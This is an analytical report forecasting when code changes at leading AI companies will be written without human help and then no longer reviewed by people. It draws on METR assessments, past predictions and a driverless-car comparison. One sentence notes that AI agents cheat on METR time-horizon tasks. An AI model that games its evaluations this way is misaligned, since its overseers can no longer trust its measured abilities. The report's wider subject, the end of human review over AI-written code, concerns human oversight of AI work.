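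For software progress to speed up 2.5-fold, labour would have to become 5.3 times as productive if experiment compute had only followed its old trend, but 2.5 times as productive if experiment compute had also grown 2.5-fold beyond that trend. In METR's simpler model, AI does 81% of the researchers' tasks in the first case and 60% in the second. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's figure of 1.9 would reduce the speed-up due to AI from 1.7 to less than 1.45.

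In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the same report as evidence of a much larger gain. If overall progress doubled because of better software, software progress must have sped up two- to threefold, since training compute didn't grow any faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

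These estimates depend heavily on the exponent for labour. Doubling the pace of software progress takes a 4-fold gain in labour under Cotra's assumption and a 3.5-fold gain under Tadepalli's. It takes about a 26-fold gain with the middle values in METR's simpler model, where labour matters much less. A gain that large would mean that AI already does 96% of the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index, in which none of the work was fully autonomous in August. Either labour matters more than METR's simpler model assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

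The amount of code Anthropic merges provides a rougher check. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who wrote the simpler model, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output if the code is as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful, given the evidence from other firms that far more code led to only slightly more software.

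Google DeepMind's experience appears to be different. Its October 2026 safety report found no significant speed-up in the company's AI research. According to Decrypt, Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. This fits the company's other figures. If agents handled 12% of the work unaided and didn't help with the rest, labour would be 1.14 times as productive (1/0.88), and progress would be about 7% faster under Cotra's assumption. Agents probably also help people work faster on the other 88%, so the effect could be larger.

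Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts can be true, since AI can do much of the work behind a gain without speeding up progress. But the interview includes no measurement to compare with the October report, so it is weak evidence of a speed-up. Feedback is likely at Anthropic, though its size is uncertain, and it is not yet established at Google.

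### An expert panel with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives far later dates for a broader milestone. The milestone is AI beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests.

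The panel answered in April and May 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, about 22 years before the panel's date. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because an Automated Coder needs to master only one occupation at one kind of company, while the panel's date depends on the last occupation in which AI surpasses humans. A panellist could expect AI to surpass programmers in 2030 and the last profession in 2050, which would put their date for coding within two years of Kokotajlo's.

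Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much shorter interval between the Automated Coder and the panel's milestone. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, which goes well beyond that milestone, would follow the Automated Coder within three years. On that view, differing definitions account for at most about three of the 22 years, and the rest comes from disagreement about how quickly AI's abilities will spread beyond coding.

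Comparing similar milestones supports this. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, but their dates are still about two decades earlier. The gap also exists partly because the panel answered before METR published its assessment, and because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

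Definitions can shift a forecast by more than this. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The panel's published dates are for all office work, so they give little reason to forecast a later date for software.

### Which dates apply to supervision

None of these models predicts when people will stop reading code. Their outputs differ in how much they can contribute to such a forecast:

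| Output | Bearing on unsupervised development |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Dates a capability at a leading AI company, which may still gain from supervising it |
| 99% automation of AI research | Dates a capability; the last 1% of tasks could include review |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Dates a capability that includes deciding what to build, but only in AI research |
| AI better than professionals in every office occupation | Too broad to date a change in software development |
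| Coding speed-up | Limits how much human time each change can take |

The speed-up is the most useful because it limits how much time people can still spend on each unit of output. If engineers produce 20 times as much as they did without AI, they can spend at most 5% of the old working time on each unit. Monperrus put review at 10–15% of developers' hours at large organisations. Even if engineers did nothing but review, a change that used to get an hour of review would now get 20 to 30 minutes. At Kokotajlo's estimate of a doubling, the limit is 50%, which leaves room for review as thorough as before. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up, which would leave about 8%. If that figure is right and applies to ordinary coding, people there can no longer be reviewing code as thoroughly as the typical large organisation once did, even though a person still approves every change.

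## How past short-range predictions turned out

The dates that models of automated coding predict are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Shorter-range forecasts have been coming due since mid-2025, and they give some idea of how large the errors are at six or twelve months. Whether a forecast counts as correct often depends on a word or two in the original prediction.

### Predictions about how companies would work

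The best-known prediction came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 10 March 2025. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). The six months ended on 10 September 2025.

Amodei didn't specify whose code his prediction covered or which code counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction about seven months after he made it, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The table also includes a figure for other businesses, which Fortune (2026) reported in January.

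| Which code counts | Share written by AI | Was the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes, for those teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Code at most other businesses | 20% to 40% | No |

Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, he replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Most people would take "the code" to mean merged code across a company or an industry, and the prediction failed on either reading.

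It is less clear when Anthropic reached 90%. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. But Anthropic's own figure for May was only "more than 80%" of merged production code. Redwood Research took Amodei's median prediction to be 4.5 months, so even at his own company, the wait was probably two to three times as long as predicted.

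Amodei also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to get wrong. Fortune (2025) dropped it in a photo caption that week, stating that AI would be writing all code in a year, and the magazine's January 2026 article gave the deadline for 90% as six to nine months. Anyone who scores a famous prediction should therefore start from the transcript.

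In the same answer, Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. That prediction has proved much more accurate than his numerical one. He made a similar forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry "may" be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of a software engineer's work. That range ends in January 2027.

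In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028 (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

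The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may get. In October, OpenAI's agents were still finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. If the target had required agents to finish most multi-day tasks alone, OpenAI would almost certainly have missed it. But real interns need help too, so OpenAI's reading of "intern" is fair.

Fortune (2026) also noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. Unlike an outside forecaster, a company can direct staff and computing power toward its target and then decide when it has succeeded. Meeting the first target is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second. Even if it does, supervision needn't end, because OpenAI says the automated researcher it wants to build would work "under human supervision".

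### METR's trial of experienced developers

Forecasts can also be wrong about the present. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Experts and the developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

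This result describes the tools of February to June 2025, before most developers used agents, and it is no guide to what agents do today.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference, and Bowley warns against citing the study as proof of an 18% gain.

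METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

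A trial can miss most of a speed-up if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each without AI and 9.5 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

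METR concludes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim of a "material acceleration". The conclusion that AI sped developers up seems sound, since most of the known problems with the data would make the measured speedup too small.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea which tasks AI would help with, even though the first group had misjudged whether it helped overall. A forecasting question that relies on staff's estimates of their own speed-up could therefore resolve the wrong way even if everyone answers honestly.

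### Predictions about benchmarks

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By the end of the year it had risen to 80.9%, still below the prediction.

How bad this miss was depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project measures from 72%, which makes the predicted gain 13 points and the actual gain 2.5, or 19% of the prediction. A commenter in tdo's thread put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%, which makes the predicted gain 21 points and the actual gain 10.5, or half the prediction. The lower starting score probably leaves out OpenAI's o3, which had scored about 72% when OpenAI announced it but wasn't yet on sale.

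The AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, averaged across categories of measurable predictions. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. METR's 80% time horizon grew either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on which version of the prediction is used, because an error in the graph published with the scenario made it differ from the underlying model. The project graded its own predictions, but it published its data and reported an unflattering result.

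After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI's effect on research was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had forecast a speed-up of 1.9 times at the end of 2026. His judgment is less secure than the benchmark score because so much of METR's evidence is redacted, but the forecast, which looked too fast in February, may look too slow by December.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also had to revise a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra (2026) predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median because recent growth might have been faster.

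By 5 March, Cotra was calling the forecast "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had been released, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra now guessed that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could be measured.

Cotra's March revision may have gone too far. METR's November results put recent models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The outcome would be right at the edge of January's range, so the forecast Cotra had given up on after seven weeks would have done respectably.

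The deadline is more than three weeks away, and the question's wording could decide the result. The answer depends on what METR has reported rather than what agents can do, and METR warns that it may measure new models late or skip them. The question also doesn't specify how to count cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either below Cotra's 20th percentile or above the 80th, depending on how METR counted it.

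Some forecasts can't be scored because the test can't reliably measure long enough horizons. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's tasks at the time were unreliable above that length, so they couldn't have shown whether the prediction was accurate or far too low.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts that give a probability, since these can't be simply right or wrong. It takes the difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squares it and averages the results over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

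A survey that 421 people answered around the end of 2024 provides a small example. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its own models in each of four areas during 2025. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the outcomes:

| Risk area | Median forecast | Did the rating rise? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
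| Chemical, biological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Void; OpenAI dropped the category | Not scored |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from one surprise, so a score based on three questions means little.

A forecaster also needs good calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes far more questions than most people answer. Cotra listed five things that AI probably couldn't do in January 2026 but would be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and was about 80% sure of each. A well-calibrated forecaster would get at least four right 74% of the time, but someone whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time would still do so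 34% of the time. Getting four or five right would therefore be only weak evidence of good calibration.

Forecasts of unlikely events are even harder to judge. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress. If that doesn't happen, her forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. A forecast of 2% would score 0.0004, but we couldn't tell from one outcome which forecaster understood the situation better.

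### Why famous predictions are a poor sample

People remember predictions because they were bold, came from someone important or went badly wrong. Suppose 100 people guess how long something will take, their guesses are spread evenly between 4 and 20 months, and it takes 12. Their average guess is exactly right. But if newspapers quote only the ten boldest guesses, which are the shortest, the public will see only guesses under six months, and forecasters will seem to always expect things too soon.

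Unlike ordinary forecasters, Amodei and Altman also run companies that benefit when people believe AI is advancing quickly. For this reason, Redwood Research considers Amodei's offhand statements less reliable than Anthropic's formal documents, though it also praises him for making a prediction that others could check.

A complete record is a better guide because it includes failures that would otherwise be forgotten. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every forecast it makes for the following year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The forecasts cover much more than software, and the publishers grade their own work. The hit rate also can't measure calibration, since 48% would be good for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

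### Did benchmark forecasts err slow and workplace forecasts fast?

A common view is that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests and overestimate how quickly it will change people's work. The 2025 survey is the best test of the first claim, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored all of them. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain in the median forecast, both measured from the best scores after OpenAI announced o3. A number above 1 means forecasters underestimated the gain.

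| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

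Four of the five forecasts were too low, though two of those four were nearly exact. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least four of five would be too low about 19% of the time. The one clear overestimate was for software, the most relevant subject here. Respondents had argued that coding suited reasoning models and that companies were training hard for the software benchmark. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were sound and finds the lower-than-forecast result slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty problems held scores down, partly because the models it had run had together solved 87% of the benchmark. However, OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found faults in about 16% of the problems.

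Other forecasts for 2025 also predicted faster progress than occurred. Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, and no model passed eight hours until about six months later.

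In 2026 the errors changed direction. Cotra's January forecast looks too low, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Forecasts of coding benchmarks were too fast for most of 2025 and too slow after progress sped up, as one would expect from people who extrapolate the recent past.

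There is less evidence about workplaces, but it more consistently shows that predictions were too fast. Amodei's prediction was too fast, as were the expectations before METR's first trial. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would speed up research in 2025 more than its creators now believe it did. OpenAI met its target, but under a generous definition.

Revenue is the main exception. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents seem to have expected it to double or triple. Customers can pay for agents long before they stop checking what agents produce, so revenue is a poor measure of how closely people supervise them. Still, the underestimate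 is evidence against any general rule that AI becomes useful more slowly than people expect.

That leaves three or four workplace cases, most of them from 2025 and one famous because it was so bold. They justify moving a forecast about working practices somewhat later, but not moving a benchmark forecast in either direction.

### How much to widen a new forecast

The survey's ratios give a rough margin of error. An expected 12-month wait shrinks to about seven months if progress runs 1.74 times as fast as expected, and grows to about 21 if it runs 0.56 times as fast. If the next case resembles the last five, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking. Four of those places lie between the lowest and highest of the five, so seven to 21 months is about a 67% range. The range should probably be a little wider, since all five benchmarks come from the same year.

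The upper limit has to be higher for changes in working practice. Amodei's prediction suggests a factor of about three, but that is based on one bold forecast and may be too pessimistic for a careful one.

| Central forecast | Range for a benchmark | Range for working practice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 to 11 months | 3 to 18 months |
| 12 months | 7 to 21 months | 7 to 36 months |
| 24 months | 14 to 43 months | 14 to 72 months |

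The 12-month row has the most evidence behind it. *AI 2027*'s overall pace of 65% would turn 12 months into 18, which is within the range. Cotra's forecast is also within the range, since going from 4.8 hours to 40 takes 1.3 times as many doublings as going from 4.8 to 24.

Over six months, measurement error can affect a forecast more than the pace of progress does. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned the equivalent of about 16 months of growth. A forecaster whose question depends on one noisy measurement should use a wider range than the one in the first row, or choose a question that depends on several measurements.

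The 24-month row is mostly an assumption, because hardly any two-year forecasts with clear wording have come due. Until more do, it would be unwise to use a proportionally narrower range at 24 months than at 12. A narrower range would make sense if errors in successive years were independent and partly cancelled out, but the change of pace around 2024 lasted, and so did its effect on forecasts. METR's March 2025 extrapolation implied a wait of 39 to 75 months for a one-month time horizon, while the latest trend implies about 27. The AI Futures Project has also moved its own dates by more than a year within a few months.

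## Putting a forecast together and updating it

One question to forecast is when half of the production code changes at a leading AI company will be unaided, meaning that they need no human steering or contribution. The question has to name a company, and Google DeepMind is the obvious choice because its October 2026 figures imply that about 12% of its changes are already unaided. People may still review unaided changes, so a forecast of unsupervised development must also estimate when that review will end.

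### From 12% to half

A share of 12% has log-odds of −1.99 and a share of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the wait is 1.99 divided by the monthly gain. Three speeds cover most of what the evidence supports:

| Gain in log-odds per month | Wait from October 2026 | Half unaided | Implied share in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13 months | December 2027 | 2% |
| 0.075 | 27 months | January 2029 | 5% |
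| 0.05 | 40 months | February 2030 | 7% |

The last column extrapolates each trend back one year. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing its actual share for October 2025.

OpenAI's agents improved by 0.15 log-odds a month on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. Other changes in software work have been almost as fast. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026, a rise of 0.12 a month. Human review at the company that He and colleagues followed fell by 0.13 a month. None of these figures measures unaided changes at Google, but they show that working practices can change at about this pace for a year or more.

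The middle speed is right if roughly half of OpenAI's improvement came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The slow speed fits a company where agents already handle the easy changes and the remaining changes are much harder for them.

How much to trust each speed is a matter of judgment. Reasonable weights are 25% for the fast speed, 40% for the middle one, 25% for the slow one and 10% for a stall, in which the share doesn't reach half before 2032. Moving 15 points from the middle speed to the fast one would raise the chance of reaching half by the end of 2028 from 47% to 54%.

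The best argument for the fast speed is that AI may be helping to build better agents. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google also credits AI with speeding up the company's releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Google's October safety report found no significant acceleration of the overall research process. The fast speed therefore gets only a quarter of the weight.

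Cost is one reason to take the slow speed seriously. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. An engineer at $100 an hour costs $800 for an eight-hour day. At those prices, a company might prefer to have someone redirect an agent early rather than pay for the agent to correct its own mistake.

Agents also remain weak at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The human technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Few production changes require such an invention, so this result is stronger evidence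 against full automation than against reaching half.

None of the three speeds will hold exactly. Suppose that the true wait has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of each estimate, so that 13 months becomes roughly nine to 20. (The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution.) Past short-range forecasts missed by more than this, but part of their error came from picking the wrong speed, which the weights already allow for. The chance of reaching half unaided is then:

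| By the end of | Fast | Middle | Slow | Weighted total | During that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 6% | Under 1% | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 95% | 48% | 15% | 47% | 31% |
| 2029 | Over 99% | 81% | 45% | 69% | 22% |
| 2030 | Over 99% | 94% | 71% | 80% | 11% |
| 2031 | Over 99% | 98% | 86% | 86% | 6% |

For 2028, the total probability is 0.25 × 95% + 0.40 × 48% + 0.25 × 15%, or 47%, since a stall adds nothing. The 14% left after 2031 covers a late arrival or none. The median date is February 2029, and two thirds of the probability lies between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2031. Someone who expects a threefold overrun like the one in Amodei's prediction should give more weight to the slow speed and the stall.

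The forecast also depends on how many changes will always need a person, perhaps because only a person knows what a customer asked for. If 20% of changes always need one, agents must complete 62.5% of the rest unaided, and the wait at the middle speed grows from 27 months to 30. If 40% do, agents must complete 83% of the rest unaided, and the wait grows to 40 months.

### Adding the end of review

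How long review outlasts steering will depend on the risk of the change. The figures below are illustrative judgments, with the same mix of risks as in the earlier break-even example:

| Risk of the change | Share of all changes | Unaided when the overall share is 50% | Further delay before people stop reading unaided changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 60% | 6 months |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 24 months |
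| High | 10% | 20% | 48 months or more |

A company following only the break-even rule would probably have stopped reviewing most low-risk changes before 2029. The extra six months allow for habit and for the company's wish to see a good record first.

Each risk level contributes its share of all changes multiplied by the fraction that is unaided, but only after its review has ended. At the middle speed, the two conditions combine like this:

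| Months after half are unaided | Unaided share | Unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 42% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% |
| 24 | 84% | 78% |
| 48 | 97% | 97% |

After six months, 70% of low-risk changes are unaided. Low-risk changes make up 60% of all changes, so the unsupervised share is 42%. That share reaches half only when 83% of low-risk changes are unaided, 16 months after the overall unaided share reaches half. It then jumps at 24 months, when people stop reading medium-risk changes. A real company would reduce review more gradually.

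The same calculation gives a delay of eight months at the fast speed and 24 at the slow one. Half of Google's changes would therefore be unsupervised in August 2028, May 2030 or February 2032, depending on the speed. With the same weights and spread, the chances are:

| By the end of | Half unaided | Half unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 4% |
| 2028 | 47% | 22% |
| 2029 | 69% | 41% |
| 2030 | 80% | 58% |
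| 2031 | 86% | 70% |

The median date for half unsupervised is July 2030, 17 months later than for half unaided.

These delays could be too long, because review takes up a larger share of the work as agents speed up the writing. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which considers this an example of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Suppose writing takes 60 of the 100 units of work on a change, review takes 15 and everything else takes 25. If agents make writing ten times as fast, the total falls to 46 units, and review is about a third of it. Ending review of the 60% of changes that are low-risk would then save nine units, or about 20% of the remaining work.

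### Inputs that move together

Multiplying the separate probabilities of the two conditions gives the chance that both are met only if the conditions are independent. Better agents need less steering and also make fewer errors for reviewers to catch, so if one condition is met early, the other probably will be too.

Suppose a forecaster asks whether, by the end of 2028, half of changes will be unaided and Google will also have stopped reading routine ones. The chances depend on which speed turns out to be right:

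| Speed | Weight | Half unaided | Routine review ended | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Middle | 40% | 48% | 40% | 19% |
| Slow | 25% | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Stall | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 47% | 43% | 30% |

Multiplying the totals for the two conditions gives 20%, which is a third too low. Multiplying within each row first and then applying the weights gives 30%. Even 30% may be slightly too low, because the two conditions could also be linked within a row.

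Assuming independence can also make a forecast too high. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a 16% chance of reaching half unaided by the end of 2027, and those chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did. But the companies use similar methods and face similar problems, so the true figure is somewhere between 41% and 16%, which is what it would be if they all succeeded or failed together.

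Agreement between sources calls for the same caution. If three independent estimates are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, their average is typically off by a factor of 1.26. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because all three rely on the same models and benchmarks, the average is still typically off by a factor of 1.44, so three similar dates are hardly more informative than one.

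### Driverless cars as a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as a starting estimate. Self-driving cars are a natural case for forecasting when people will stop reviewing AI-written code. The relevant outcome is how long it took to get from cars that needed little human help to cars with no safety driver.

Waymo, the self-driving car company, reported that its safety drivers in California had to take over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016. It opened rides with no safety driver to the general public in Phoenix about four years later, in October 2020. It did not offer the public driverless freeway trips until November 2025, about nine years after its cars had come to need little help.

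Waymo has since lost some of that permission. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

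The comparison with driving holds in two ways. Permission came first where driving was easiest, much as firms stop reviewing low-risk changes first. Permission for the riskiest driving was also withdrawn after a few alarming failures, despite a good average record. A software company could similarly resume reviewing payment code after an outage while still letting small interface changes through unreviewed.

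The comparison with self-driving cars fails in other ways. A company can usually restore the previous version of its software, but it can't undo a car crash. Most software also needs no permit, so a company can stop reviewing code without outside approval. These differences suggest shorter delays for software than for cars. However, a faulty software change can reach every user within minutes, while one car's mistake affects only the people nearby.

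The starting points differ too. If a trip averages five miles, one takeover every 5,000 miles means that 99.9% of trips were completed without help. Counting Waymo's four years from the date when half of code changes are completed without help would treat 50% as equivalent to 99.9%.

The comparison with cars is most useful for judging the delay for high-risk code. A nine-year delay there wouldn't change the date when half of changes are unsupervised, since low-risk changes alone can reach that share, but it would keep the unsupervised share below 90% until the nine years ended. If review of all changes continued for at least four years after half of them were unaided, the date for half unsupervised would move from May 2030 to January 2033 at the middle speed. Some companies have already stopped reading many changes, so this scenario deserves perhaps a 10% weight, which adds about three months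 to the average forecast.

### Pauses and rules

All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development for long, but leading AI companies have asked for the means to do so. Anthropic wants the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted by The Decoder. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed a similar statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which warns that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

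A pause in building new models would probably delay the half-unaided date by less than the length of the pause, because companies would keep getting better at using the models they had. If half of the monthly gain at the middle speed comes from new models and half from better use of existing ones, the log-odds would rise by 0.45 instead of 0.90 during a 12-month pause, which would delay the date by six months.

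A compulsory wait between models could matter as much as a single pause. If a new generation arrives every six months and a rule adds a three-month wait, progress from new models slows by a third. If new models account for half the monthly gain, as before, the total gain falls from 0.075 to 0.0625 a month, and the date when half the work is unaided moves back five months. If they account for all of it, the gain falls to 0.05, the slow speed, and the delay is 13 months.

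A possible pause should move a forecast much less than one that has begun. A 20% chance of a six-month delay moves the average date back by just over one month. The effect also depends on who takes part. If only Anthropic stopped, Google's date might hardly change, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads.

A rule requiring human approval works differently, because it limits the unsupervised share of changes without necessarily slowing agents down. If the rule covered 40% of changes, agents would have to complete 83% of the others unaided for half of all changes to be unsupervised, and if it covered 45%, they would have to complete 91%. If it covered more than half, there would be no date to forecast until the rule changed, however good agents became.

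### Common mistakes

Most of these errors leave visible signs in the forecast or its working:

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Mixing measures | One line joins figures with different definitions, or one company's level with another company's growth rate |
| Carrying a straight line past its range | The forecast passes 100%, or depends on tasks longer than any in the test |
| Counting one trend twice | Two inputs would both have to change if a single report turned out to be wrong |
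| Treating linked events as independent | The forecaster multiplies two overall chances without asking whether the same cause affects both |
| Confusing unaided with unsupervised | The forecast ends human review on the day that agents stop needing corrections |
| Leaving no room for failure | The chances for the listed years add up to 100% |
| Following the latest news | The date moves sharply after each new model, then moves back |

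Headlines make it easy to mix measures. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the share of work Claude leads, which can include work done with human help, while Google's 12% is the share done unaided. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a gain of at least 0.59 a month in log-odds. Applying that rate to Google's share would mix the two measures and give a forecast of half unaided by February 2027.

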